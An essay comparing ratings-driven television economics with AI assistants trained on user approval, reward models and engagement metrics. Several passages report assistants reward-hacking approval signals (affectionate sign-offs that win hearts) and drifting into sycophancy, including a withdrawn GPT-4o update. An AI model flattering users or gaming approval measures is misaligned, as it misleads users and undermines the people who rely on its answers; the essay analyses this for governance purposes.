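# What ratings-driven broadcasting can teach about governing AI assistants trained on user approval

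## What do television ratings and chatbot feedback have in common?

Ratings are estimates of how many people watch or listen to a programme. Commercial broadcasters have used them since the 1930s to set advertising prices and choose programmes. Governments have spent much of that time trying to correct the results, mostly by putting duties on private stations or paying for public ones. Makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT now rely in part on similar measures. They collect data on which answers users like and how often users come back, and use it to train models and decide which version to release. Broadcasting offers a long record of what happens when firms rely on such measures and which remedies helped, but how much of it applies to AI assistants depends on how similar the two cases are.

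### How ratings are made and sold

Advertising-funded television broadcasters attract an audience with free programmes, then sell advertisers access to that audience. Jonathan Levy, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission (the US broadcasting regulator), describes this business in a foreword to *Rating the Audience* (2011), by Balnaves, O’Regan and Goldsmith. Because viewers pay nothing, broadcasters have no price to show how much viewers value a programme. They know mainly the size of the audience and its make-up by age, sex or income. A viewer who loves a programme counts the same in the total as one who has left the set on.

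A programme's *rating* is the percentage of all households (or people) in a city, country or demographic group that are watching it. Its *share* is the percentage of those watching television at the time who have chosen that programme. If a town has 1,000 homes, 600 have a set on and 150 are watching a quiz show, the quiz show has a rating of 15 and a share of 25. Advertisers typically pay per thousand people reached. At an illustrative $20 per thousand, a spot shown to five million viewers costs $100,000. If the audience estimate is a tenth lower, the price falls by $10,000, however much the remaining viewers enjoy the programme.

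Balnaves and colleagues call ratings a currency because buyers and sellers have agreed to trade on them. Ratings also determine which programmes survive, though a large audience is not always enough. The American western *Gunsmoke* had high ratings but lost its sponsor's favour because its viewers were too old and too rural. Audience measurement can also help a station attract advertisers. In 1942 the owner of a New York FM radio station, worried that advertisers would see its listeners as a narrow group of classical-music lovers, commissioned a study from the measurement firm Nielsen. The study found listeners in every income group, and the station's promotion director sent the results to advertising clients.

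Measurement firms don't count every viewer. They recruit a sample of households, called a panel, and use it to estimate the audience across the whole population. The earliest firms telephoned people and asked what they were listening to or had heard. Next came diaries, in which panel members write down what they watch or hear. Household meters automatically record which channel a set is showing, but not who is in the room. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, people meters add a remote control that distinguishes each member of the household. In the United States, Nielsen now combines a panel of more than 42,000 homes with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions in 45 million households (Nielsen, 2025). Those devices record what was on the screen but not who lives in the home, so Nielsen has to infer it. The company has announced changes to the machine-learning tool that makes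 this inference, along with greater use of wrist-worn meters that pick up the sound of a programme (Nielsen, 2026). Ratings are still estimates, subject to error and occasionally to fraud.

### How user approval enters an assistant's training

An assistant starts as a language model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and each response receives scores called reward signals. An update then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

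That score has to come from somewhere. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. (Sometimes another model does the picking.) Raters cannot judge every answer that training produces, so the maker trains a separate *reward model* to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number $r$. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

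$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that raters made. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The formula has no term for truth or the user's good. One rater may prefer an answer for its accuracy and another for its warmth, but the data records both choices the same way.

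These raters are often paid annotators working to guidelines. Ordinary users' approval comes in later, for example through live feedback. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a response. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose hearts partly because they are correlated with return visits. Users whose proportion of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

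User approval can also influence a model through A/B tests, in which a developer shows two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A/B tests select for approval even when the reward signal includes no user data, because the version users like is more likely to be released. A television network makes a similar selection when it renews its popular series.

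Retention, the proportion of users who come back, can also guide the whole development process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a reward model on the rankings. It then trained a new version against the reward model and ran a seven-day A/B test to measure how often and how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts user behaviour in more detail, built for Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, Ash. The model makes 39 predictions about what a user will do after each reply, such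 as agree, complain or return within some number of days. A weighted sum of these predictions is then used to select better replies for training.

### From goal to gap

Both industries can be described in the same four steps.

| Step | Commercial television | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| A valued goal | Programmes worth the viewer's time | Answers that are accurate and serve the user |
| A proxy measure | Ratings | Raters' choices, thumbs-up clicks, return visits |
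| Pressure to raise the proxy | Advertising income, renewal and cancellation | Training on a reward signal, A/B tests between versions |
| A gap that grows under pressure | Programmes that hold an audience without being worth more to it | Answers that please without being better |

A proxy measure is an easily counted quantity that stands in for what one really wants. It is usually a fair guide at first. People mostly watch things they like, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. But selecting hard on the proxy widens the gap between it and what one wants. Suppose a programme's audience score is the sum of its worth and something unrelated, such as a cliffhanger before each advertising break, and that the two vary independently along bell curves of equal width. A programme 2 points above average in audience will, on average, be 1 point above average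 in worth, while one 10 points above will be only 5 points above in worth, so the gap grows from 1 point to 5.

Worth has still risen in this example, though, and a widening gap is not harmful in itself. Harm begins when increasing the unrelated part undermines the goal, as when the easiest way to win approval is to tell people what they want to hear.

Meta's heart experiment shows this pressure. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. Over-optimizing for hearts also produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without helping anyone. Engineers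 call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a similar case. The reward model preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but in the A/B test use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of answer on which the reward model was unreliable, and they then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. The failure is well documented because Meta measured engagement as well as the reward model's preference. But engagement was also the test's main standard of success, so the result would not have shown a gap between engagement and the user's benefit. Television ratings have the same limitation, since a better panel makes the estimate of the audience more accurate but doesn't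 measure what the programme was worth to that audience.

The pressure acts faster on chatbots than on television. Television executives read the ratings and then decide what to change, typically over weeks or a season, and people still have to write the next programme. In chatbot training, the reward signal changes the assistant directly. Each training run in the heart experiment took roughly 10,000 steps, over one or two days.

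In assistants, the gap often takes the form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Kindness alone is not sycophancy. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish empathic support from endorsement. An assistant can sympathize with someone who has quarrelled with a sister without agreeing, after hearing only one side, that the sister was to blame. They argue that training on preferences predictably blurs this distinction, because raters judge an answer before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

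Small habits in how users give feedback add to the effect. Nie and colleagues observed that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and to skip it when the assistant asks a clarifying question. A reward model trained on those clicks favours pleasantries, and it favours long answers over useful questions. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that choosing replies purely for user agreement achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention from their full mix of signals, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and so disclosed less. These were predictions about simulated people, but they suggest that retention alone would barely distinguish a flattering chatbot from a carefully balanced one. OpenAI encountered the problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

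### A disputed label

*Engagement* means how much and how often people use a service, measured by time spent, messages sent or return visits. An *engagement-optimized assistant* is one that its maker trains, tunes or selects to raise user approval or engagement, whether or not the maker calls this the goal. This definition is broad because it does not depend on motive, and it covers cases that differ considerably in degree.

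Meta's chat characters clearly fit the definition above, since Nie and colleagues write that the models behind them "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". OpenAI rejects the description for ChatGPT. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is useful. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, a New York Times investigation concluded that OpenAI had tuned the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. ChatGPT fits the definition at least in part, because OpenAI uses approval and usage data to help decide which versions to release.

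This need not be sinister, since people also go back to things that work. Zhu and colleagues say that retention is not the objective of their training, which balances it against signs of users' welfare, and that heavier users of Ash improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. That association doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or whether people who were getting better anyway kept using it. But it is a good reason to use "engagement-optimized" only to describe how a model was chosen, and to leave open whether the model does harm.

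### Three kinds of remedy

Governments that disliked what ratings did to broadcasting have had three broad kinds of remedy, each acting on a different part of the process. The first, imposing duties on private firms, leaves the commercial pressure in place but restricts how firms may respond to it. A licence condition, for instance, may require a private broadcaster to carry a certain amount of news in return for the right to use the airwaves. The second, publicly funding alternatives such as the BBC in Britain or PBS stations in the United States, weakens the pressure itself, because these broadcasters' income does not depend directly on selling audiences to advertisers. They have a legal mandate that states what they must provide beyond what draws the largest audience. The third acts on the proxy, the ratings themselves, by controlling who counts the audience, by what method and under whose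 audit. In the United States, an industry body called the Media Rating Council does the auditing, and its *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Status Update* (2026) describes its continuing review of Nielsen's changes of method.

Each family could have a counterpart for AI, such as a duty to test for sycophancy before release, a publicly funded assistant, or an outside audit of reward signals. Governments can also leave the matter to audiences, and the case for this is stronger than television's critics have tended to admit. Levy points out that viewers have a stake in ratings too. If ratings undercount a minority group, advertisers have less reason to pay for programmes that appeal to it, and the group may find fewer programmes it likes. A government that overrides ratings must also decide on other grounds what people ought to be offered. Whether it should ever do so depends on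 how far people's choices can be trusted as evidence of what is good for them.

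## Why might giving audiences what they choose serve them badly?

Broadcasters that compete for ratings may fail to supply what viewers want, even if every viewer knows what that is. A separate problem is that a person may watch for three hours tonight and wish tomorrow that they had watched for only one. Some remedies for gaps in supply do not help people who watch too much.

### Why rival channels show the same programmes

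The American economist Peter Steiner published the classic model of programme choice in 1952, writing about radio. He assumed that each listener wants one type of programme and switches off if no station offers it. He also assumed that each station seeks the largest possible audience, and that stations offering the same type split that type's audience equally.

In a hypothetical town, 6,000 television viewers want quizzes, 2,500 want drama and 1,600 want documentaries. The first channel shows quizzes. A second channel would get 2,500 viewers by showing drama, but 3,000 by showing quizzes and splitting that audience with the first. Both channels therefore show quizzes, and 4,100 people watch nothing. A third channel would get only 2,000 viewers from quizzes, so it shows drama. The fourth shows quizzes, because 2,000 viewers is still more than the 1,600 who want documentaries. The fifth channel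 is the first to show documentaries, because a fourth quiz channel would get only 1,500 viewers.

| Channels | Rival owners show | Viewers served | A single owner shows | Viewers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiz | 6,000 | Quiz | 6,000 |
| 2 | Two quizzes | 6,000 | Quiz, drama | 8,500 |
| 3 | Two quizzes, drama | 8,500 | Quiz, drama, documentary | 10,100 |
| 4 | Three quizzes, drama | 8,500 | Quiz, drama, documentary | 10,100 |
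| 5 | Three quizzes, drama, documentary | 10,100 | Quiz, drama, documentary | 10,100 |

A single owner of several channels would gain nothing by airing a second quiz show, because it would only move viewers from one of its channels to another. Steiner concluded that a monopoly could therefore serve more people than competing stations would.

That conclusion depends on viewers refusing to watch anything but their favourite. Beebe (1977), in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, gave counterexamples to Steiner's result that centre on viewers' second choices. Suppose the town's drama and documentary fans will watch a quiz when their own favourite is not on. One quiz now draws all 10,100 people, so a single owner has no reason to pay for anything else, however many channels it has. Competing channels also show only quizzes at first, and drama now appears only once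 there are five channels, and documentaries once there are six. With enough channels, competition therefore serves minority tastes better than monopoly does. Until those other programmes appear, anyone reading the ratings would conclude that the whole town prefers quizzes.

### Small audiences that care a lot

Because ratings count every viewer equally, a small but devoted audience can also go unserved. At the $20 per thousand viewers used earlier, the town's documentary audience brings in $32. If a programme costs $40 to make, no channel will show documentaries, even if there are a hundred. Yet if each documentary fan would pay 10 cents, a documentary is worth $160 to them in total, four times its cost. Drama brings in $50, so a channel will show it even if its viewers would hardly miss it.

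Spence and Owen (1977), in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, analysed this bias and asked whether charging viewers would remove it. In the case above it would, since a price of 10 cents raises $160. But suppose that 30 of the documentary fans would pay $1 each and the other 1,570 only 1 cent. Together they value the programme at $45.70, more than it costs. Charging $1 would raise $30 and charging 1 cent would raise $16, and neither would cover the cost. Spence and Owen concluded that pay television is also biased against programmes that a few people value intensely, though less so than television funded by advertising. Charging also shuts out people who would have enjoyed the programme, even though sending it to one more home costs nothing extra.

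### Too much television, or too little

Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, objected that this earlier work took the number and price of advertisements as fixed. It also ignored the value of advertising to advertisers, who use it to tell people about new products. In their own model, two channels can each carry one of two types of programme, and each advertisement lowers a viewer's enjoyment by an amount $\gamma$. If a programme carries $a$ advertisements, the least eager of those advertisers would pay $p(a)$ to reach one viewer. When everyone is watching something anyway, another advertisement does more good than harm as long as $p(a)$ is greater than $\gamma$. The best number is therefore where

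$$p(a)=\gamma$$

Advertisements annoy viewers, but a free channel loses money from that annoyance only when viewers leave. It may therefore carry too few advertisements if viewers see the rival's programme as a close substitute, because many would leave, or too many if they strongly prefer its own programme.

Channels can also produce too little programming, because the advertising income from a programme may be much less than the programme is worth to viewers. They can produce too much when a new channel earns its income by taking viewers from an existing one. In the quiz town, the second channel earns $60 from a programme that costs $40, although its 3,000 viewers already had a quiz to watch. A town can therefore spend too much on television in total and still have no documentaries.

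Anderson and Coate found that letting channels charge viewers can make society worse off. One reason is that these channels show too few advertisements. A channel that charges can compensate viewers for another advertisement by cutting its subscription price by $\gamma$, so it adds advertisements until the extra income per viewer falls to $\gamma$. But to sell another slot, it has to lower the price of all its slots, so the extra income is less than $p(a)$ and the channel stops before it reaches the number that is best for society.

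None of this makes a general case for regulation, because whether a market has too many programmes or too few depends on quantities such as $\gamma$ that a regulator would struggle to measure.

### When people choose against their own preferences

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. It fails when momentary choices differ from a person's *considered preferences*, what the person would choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

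They built a mathematical model of this for online platforms, where a user goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. The user has a forward-looking self, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive self. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the forward-looking self, until that self has had enough. The chance of still being interested after each item is $q$. Each item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After any item, there is a chance $p$ that the impulsive self takes the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". For a user who chooses to visit, the expected net benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are

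$$S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first fraction covers items that the user wants and the second covers items that the user takes after having had enough. Both kinds lengthen the session, but the unwanted ones reduce the benefit. With $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$, the results look like this:

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
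|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A company that tracks only session length cannot tell the last two rows apart, because engagement doubles in both, even though the user's benefit doubles in one and disappears in the other. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user sees that visiting isn't worthwhile and quits, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. The company in this model wants to make users happy but relies on the wrong evidence.

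Compulsive content is not always bad for the user. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, items become more enjoyable as they become more compulsive, so the user gains up to a point and then loses. Even so, the content that produces the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The model also assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly, so nobody ends up worse off than if the platform did not exist. People who misjudge themselves could end up worse off. The model shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning company, but not how often this happens.

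### Does television make people less satisfied?

People may watch too much television because it offers easy, immediate pleasure, while harms such as lost sleep and neglected friends come later. *Does watching TV make us happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2006) looked for signs of this in a 2002–2003 survey of 42,021 people in 22 countries. Respondents reported how long they watched on an average weekday and rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The analysis adjusted for country, income, age, education, marital status, employment and other characteristics.

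Compared with people who watched less than half an hour of television a day, those who watched between half an hour and two and a half hours scored about 0.10 points lower, and heavier viewers scored 0.18 points lower. For comparison, people who had never married and had no partner scored 0.53 points lower than married people. People who watched no television also scored slightly lower than the lightest viewers, though that difference may be due to chance.

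The gap was larger among people who could easily have used the time for something else. Among employees with flexible hours, those who watched for more than half an hour a day scored 0.33 to 0.38 points lower than the lightest viewers, while the differences among employees with little control over their hours were small and may be due to chance. Frey and colleagues argue that this contrast is hard to explain if unhappy people simply turn to television, since unhappy people with fixed hours could do the same. But they accept that they cannot establish causation from their data.

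In surveys, Americans rated television in general lower than what they watched themselves. In a 1985 time-use study, people gave their own viewing 7.8 out of 10 for enjoyment. In other surveys, television in general got 5.9 in 1975 and 4.8 in 1995. This could mean that people enjoy programmes in the moment and regret them later, or that they are embarrassed to admit how much they like television.

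Benesch, Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *TV Channels, Self-Control and Happiness*, studied how having more television channels affects life satisfaction. People with good self-control should gain from extra channels or at worst ignore them, but people with poor self-control get more temptation along with better programmes and may lose overall. Across 127,949 people in 76 national samples, the number of channels had no clear effect on average life satisfaction. Among the 10% who watched the most relative to similar people, satisfaction was 0.12 points lower in a country with ten channels than in one with three, though this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence is firmer that heavy viewers fared worse with more channels than light viewers did, but countries with many channels also differ from countries with few in other ways.

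Benesch and colleagues cite a study of Israeli neighbourhoods that is closer to an experiment. In the year after cable television arrived, the share of viewers who said they often watched more than they intended rose from 28% to 41%.

*Television, health, and happiness* (Chadi and Hoffmann, 2026) provides much better evidence on cause and effect, and it points the other way. West Germany had no commercial television until 1984, and for several years afterwards few households could receive it. In 1988 commercial channels obtained some spare frequencies on transmitters built decades earlier for public broadcasting. People near those transmitters could now watch commercial television with an ordinary aerial, while people elsewhere could not. Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same individuals from 1987 to 1989. Where the signal was strongest, viewing rose by about 1.6 hours a week and life satisfaction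 by 0.29 points, compared with the rest of the country. Health did not get worse. Even the heaviest quarter of viewers became more satisfied, and the gain was still there in 1992.

In a simple comparison within the same survey, people who watched more were still less satisfied. Chadi and Hoffmann conclude that such correlations probably arise because unhappy people watch more. This seriously weakens the case that Frey and colleagues made from a single survey.

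It doesn't show that more television is always good for people. These viewers had few channels and averaged about 20 hours a week, so they may not yet have reached the point where more viewing does harm. A rise of 0.29 points is also large for 1.6 extra hours, and some of it may have come from people enjoying the hours they already watched more. Either way, they were better off for having the new channels, which made their money from advertising and showed mostly light entertainment.

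### The case for trusting audiences

Many economists who wanted to leave programme choice to audiences agreed that ratings are a poor guide to what people want. Ronald Coase, a British economist who worked in the United States, was the most influential. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), he rejected the usual argument that governments must choose who broadcasts because frequencies are scarce. He noted that land and labour are also scarce, and that prices allocate them. He proposed that the government sell rights to frequencies, which would also reduce officials' power over what stations put on air. Coase later argued for subscription television because advertising-funded channels choose programmes for their value to advertisers, and viewers cannot outbid the advertisers.

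On this view, regulators helped create the failures they then tried to correct. Robert Crandall, an economist who had advised a member of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in 1978 that the commission's way of allocating channels had restrained competition and produced monopoly profits. Those profits paid for "merit" programmes, which the commission thought worthwhile but stations would not have shown for their audience appeal. In the quiz town, that would be like allowing only two channels and then ordering one to show a documentary.

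In Britain, the Peacock Committee made the fullest official statement of *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that viewers and listeners are the best judges of their own interests. Margaret Thatcher's government had asked the committee, chaired by the economist Alan Peacock, whether the BBC should carry advertising. Its 1986 report advised against this, partly because competition for advertising income would narrow the range of programmes. It recommended moving gradually to a market in which viewers could pay many competing suppliers directly. It also accepted that public money should still support some programmes that people would back as citizens but not pay enough for as customers.

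These proposals face the charge of paternalism, that regulators who override audiences impose their own tastes. Broadcasting boards tend to be made up of educated, influential people, who may undervalue programmes that help others relax after work. West Germany, for example, long excluded commercial television. The official reason was a shortage of frequencies, but Chadi and Hoffmann also describe a deep public distrust of television. When the new channels arrived, satisfaction rose among people at every level of income and education. If their estimates are right, the exclusion had deprived viewers of some satisfaction for years.

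Appealing to people's considered preferences partly answers the charge of paternalism, because the standard is their own judgement rather than an official's. Someone who wants to stop after one episode loses nothing if the next one no longer starts by itself. But an outsider still has to find out what people would choose on reflection, and people may give the answer that sounds respectable. Considered preferences aren't always right either, since a tired parent who meant to read but watched a quiz show may have made the better choice.

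People can also limit their own viewing. Frey and colleagues cite viewers who lock the television in a cupboard or put an uncomfortable chair in front of it as evidence of a self-control problem, but a defender of consumer sovereignty could equally say that these adults have solved the problem. The argument from considered preferences therefore supports tools that help people keep to their own plans, such as time limits they set themselves, more strongly than rules about what they may watch.

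### What more channels and direct payment can fix

Much of the early theory assumed that channels were scarce. Wildman and Owen, in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, noted that new technology and regulatory reform were reducing that scarcity. Cable, satellite and the internet have since made channels plentiful and allowed companies to charge viewers directly, so both market remedies are now available.

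| Problem | More channels | Direct payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals duplicate popular programmes | Solve it if the minority audience can cover a programme's cost | Helps if the minority will pay more |
| A small audience cares a lot | No help if advertising income is too low | Often solves it, but shuts out people who will not pay |
| The number of advertisements is wrong | Competition for viewers reduces it, sometimes too far | Can also reduce it too far |
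| People watch more than they would on reflection | May make it worse | Depends on how people pay |
| Non-viewers benefit from a programme | No help | No help |

News is the usual example of a programme that benefits people who do not watch it. If some residents learn from the news that their mayor is corrupt and vote the mayor out, everyone in the town gains. Viewers have little reason to spend money or attention for their neighbours' benefit, so a market will tend to supply too little of such news.

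Direct payment helps self-control less than one might expect. A charge for each programme may help someone stop, because it applies at the moment of choice. With a flat monthly subscription, the next hour adds no charge, though subscribers must occasionally decide whether the service is worth having. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, only the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of considered preferences than session length is. They are still a crude measure, because users return whether their net benefit is 5 or 1. The same applies to the return visits that makers of AI assistants track. An assistant can easily serve minority tastes because it writes a new answer for each user, but its maker still has to work out whether people come back because it helps them.

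## What did competition for ratings do to programmes and viewers?

Much of the best evidence comes from news, because researchers can compare how several channels cover the same day's events. American news became lighter as viewers gained more channels. *Market Demand for Civic Affairs News* (Zaller, 2014) cites two counts. In a sample of news outlets, the share of stories with no public-policy content rose from 35% in 1980 to 50% in 1999. On the three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, the share with no civic content rose from 42% in 1969 to 64% in 1997. Much else changed in those decades, so the trend alone does not show that ratings made the news lighter.

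Competition could have had this effect either because viewers wanted lighter news or because executives wrongly believed they did. Dan Rather, who presented the CBS evening news, took the second view in a 1993 speech to news directors, calling it a lie that information is bad for news. If Rather was right, channels could have made the news more serious without losing viewers. Otherwise, they would have lost viewers by doing so, and someone would have had to bear that loss.

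### Did viewers want lighter news?

Thomas Patterson, a political scientist at Harvard, found in a survey that 63% of respondents preferred news that keeps mainly to major events and issues. They followed the news more than other respondents did and were more likely to think it was poor and getting worse. Patterson argued that news programmes were driving away their most loyal viewers with *soft news* (sport, celebrities, fashion and the like) to win people who would soon leave anyway.

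But people like to sound serious in surveys. In an Italian election survey, 80% of respondents said they watched television news every day. *The Revealed Demand for Hard vs. Soft News* (Gambaro, Larcinese and colleagues, 2021) compared this with metered viewing and found that fewer than 3% of people did.

Zaller avoided the problem by studying the three networks' evening news in 1995 and 1996 with data from Nielsen's people meters, which were then in about 4,100 homes. A research assistant read a summary of each story and scored the story from 1 to 5 for how useful it was to a citizen. A report on the war in Chechnya got a 5 and one on a fatal fire got a 2. Zaller also counted the time each programme gave to the trial of O.J. Simpson, a celebrity athlete accused of two murders.

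Zaller compared the networks with each other on the same day, because big events can distort comparisons between days. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, was important to citizens and also drew large audiences, which might suggest that viewers like civic news. If ABC's stories scored 5 and NBC's scored 4, the analysis used the one-point difference and the difference between the two programmes' ratings.

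Softer news drew slightly more viewers. A network that scored one point higher than a rival on the civic scale for a month lost about 0.6 percentage points of audience relative to that rival. One extra Simpson story a day for a month gained a network between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, though this may be due to chance. The real differences between networks were much smaller than one point on the civic scale. NBC averaged 0.24 points below ABC and ran a little more Simpson coverage, which together would explain about a quarter of a percentage point of audience. NBC gained 1.8 percentage points over the two years, so most of its rise probably had other causes.

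Ratings could have had a large influence even though these effects are small. The economist James Hamilton argued that a news director adds soft stories to attract people who barely care for news, and stops when regular viewers are annoyed enough to leave. At that point, slightly more or less soft news hardly changes the ratings. If a network could still gain a lot by going softer, its managers would probably have done so already. Zaller's results fit this account, and also his own theory that journalists, who want the respect of other journalists, offer slightly more civic news than viewers want.

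Italian viewers, by contrast, seemed to prefer hard news to soft news. Gambaro and colleagues matched minute-by-minute viewing records for about 15,000 people in 2009 and 2010 to a database of the stories on six evening news programmes. They classed politics, the economy and world affairs as hard news, and crimes, accidents and disasters as sensational news. In an average minute, 1.97% of viewers left during a hard story, 4.2% during a soft one and 1.70% during a sensational one.

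Those raw figures exaggerate the difference, because soft stories tend to come late in a programme. Gambaro and colleagues therefore compared stories within the same five-minute block. Between the 15th and 20th minutes, 1.99% of viewers left per minute during hard news and 2.56% during soft news. There was no clear difference in the first five minutes. The gap was also smaller when they compared stories on the same channel, though it remained clear in the last 10 to 15 minutes.

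Viewers' choice of programme did not suggest a strong taste for soft news either. Two of the programmes began at seven o'clock. The one on state-owned RAI 3 carried about 18 minutes of hard news and 4 of soft news, while the one on Silvio Berlusconi's Rete 4 carried about 14 minutes of hard news and 10 of soft news. RAI 3's programme had more than twice the audience, although the channels also differed in their politics.

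The American and Italian results conflict less than they seem to. Zaller counted the Simpson murder trial as soft news, and in Italy crime, accidents and disasters held viewers best. The two studies also measured different things. Zaller looked at which programme had the larger audience, while Gambaro and colleagues looked at who left once they were watching. A football story may bore someone who came for the politics and still attract someone who would otherwise have skipped the news.

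Two further Italian results fit this explanation. People who watched only a small part of a programme saw a disproportionate amount of soft news, though some of them may have switched on near the end. The published version of the study, *The revealed demand for hard versus soft news* (2025), adds that people who left during a soft story were more likely to look for another news programme, apparently because they wanted news and were no longer getting it.

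### Does better reporting cost viewers?

*We Interrupt This Newscast* (2007), by Tom Rosenstiel, Marion Just and colleagues, analysed 33,911 stories from 154 local stations in the United States and found that how a station reported a story mattered more for ratings than the story's topic. Many local journalists thought they needed crime and accidents to hold an audience, but stations could build one by finding more sources, consulting experts and explaining why a story mattered locally.

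Zaller objected that earlier work from the same research project measured quality by the craft of reporting, so a well-sourced story about an axe murder could score higher than a plain report on the city council. Viewers may therefore reward careful reporting and still prefer crime stories to council reports. The results are also correlations, and a well-run station might have better reporters and, for other reasons, higher ratings. Even so, the results count against the belief that a station must choose between good reporting and an audience.

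Audience figures can also influence journalists directly. In a survey experiment, Kenza Lamot and Peter Van Aelst showed Belgian journalists online audience figures, which affected how prominently the journalists placed stories (*Beaten by Chartbeat?*, 2020). The evidence is causal, but it comes from hypothetical choices about online news, not from a television newsroom.

Arbaoui, De Swert and van der Brug compared 14 television systems in *Sensationalism in News Coverage* (2020) and found more sensational news where broadcasters depended more on commercial revenue. But countries that rely heavily on advertising also differ from others in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the sensationalism commercial revenue caused.

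### Why cable news favoured the culture war

American cable news provides stronger evidence. From the 1950s to the 1980s, viewers had little to watch besides three regulated networks, which could run news at a loss for the prestige. Cable channels such as CNN, Fox News and MSNBC had to fill 24 hours a day with news and compete with films and sport. *The Business of the Culture War* (Noy and Rao, 2026) examines how this changed which subjects the news covered.

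They sorted national television news from 1968 to 2022 and political campaign advertisements from 1960 to 2022 into 88 topics. They then labelled each topic as economic (such as jobs and taxes), cultural (such as crime, immigration, race and abortion) or other. To check that these labels were not arbitrary, they had a computer divide the 25 topics with a full set of results into two groups, using only those results. The groups corresponded to the economic and cultural labels.

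Cable channels mostly covered culture, while politicians mostly talked about economics. In the 2016 elections, about three quarters of political advertising but only one quarter of cable coverage concerned the economy, according to an earlier version of the paper cited in Levine's *the Democratic Party and the media environment*. In 2022, 70% of cable coverage was about cultural issues. The broadcast networks have historically given more time to economics than cable has, but their mix of topics has been moving towards cable's.

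Noy and Rao used second-by-second viewing data from smart televisions and set-top boxes to find out whether cultural coverage raised ratings. They compared how long people stayed after tuning in to a cultural segment or an economic one. Because people who tune in to different programmes may have different habits, they adjusted for what was normal on that date, in that time slot and for that programme in that month. For example, if a quarter of an hour of *Hannity*, a Fox News opinion programme, covered a cultural subject on Thursday 13 June 2019, they checked whether viewers stayed longer than expected.

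Viewers stayed longer for cultural segments than for economic ones. When a programme replaced a cultural segment with an economic one, its audience fell by 2.2%, according to *A very simple explanation for why politics is broken*, a 2026 Vox article by Eric Levitz. That is about a sixth of the loss from an advertising break. The segments were not assigned at random, and producers may choose a cultural story when it is unusually gripping. But the adjustments made in the analysis rule out many simpler explanations, such as popular presenters who prefer cultural subjects.

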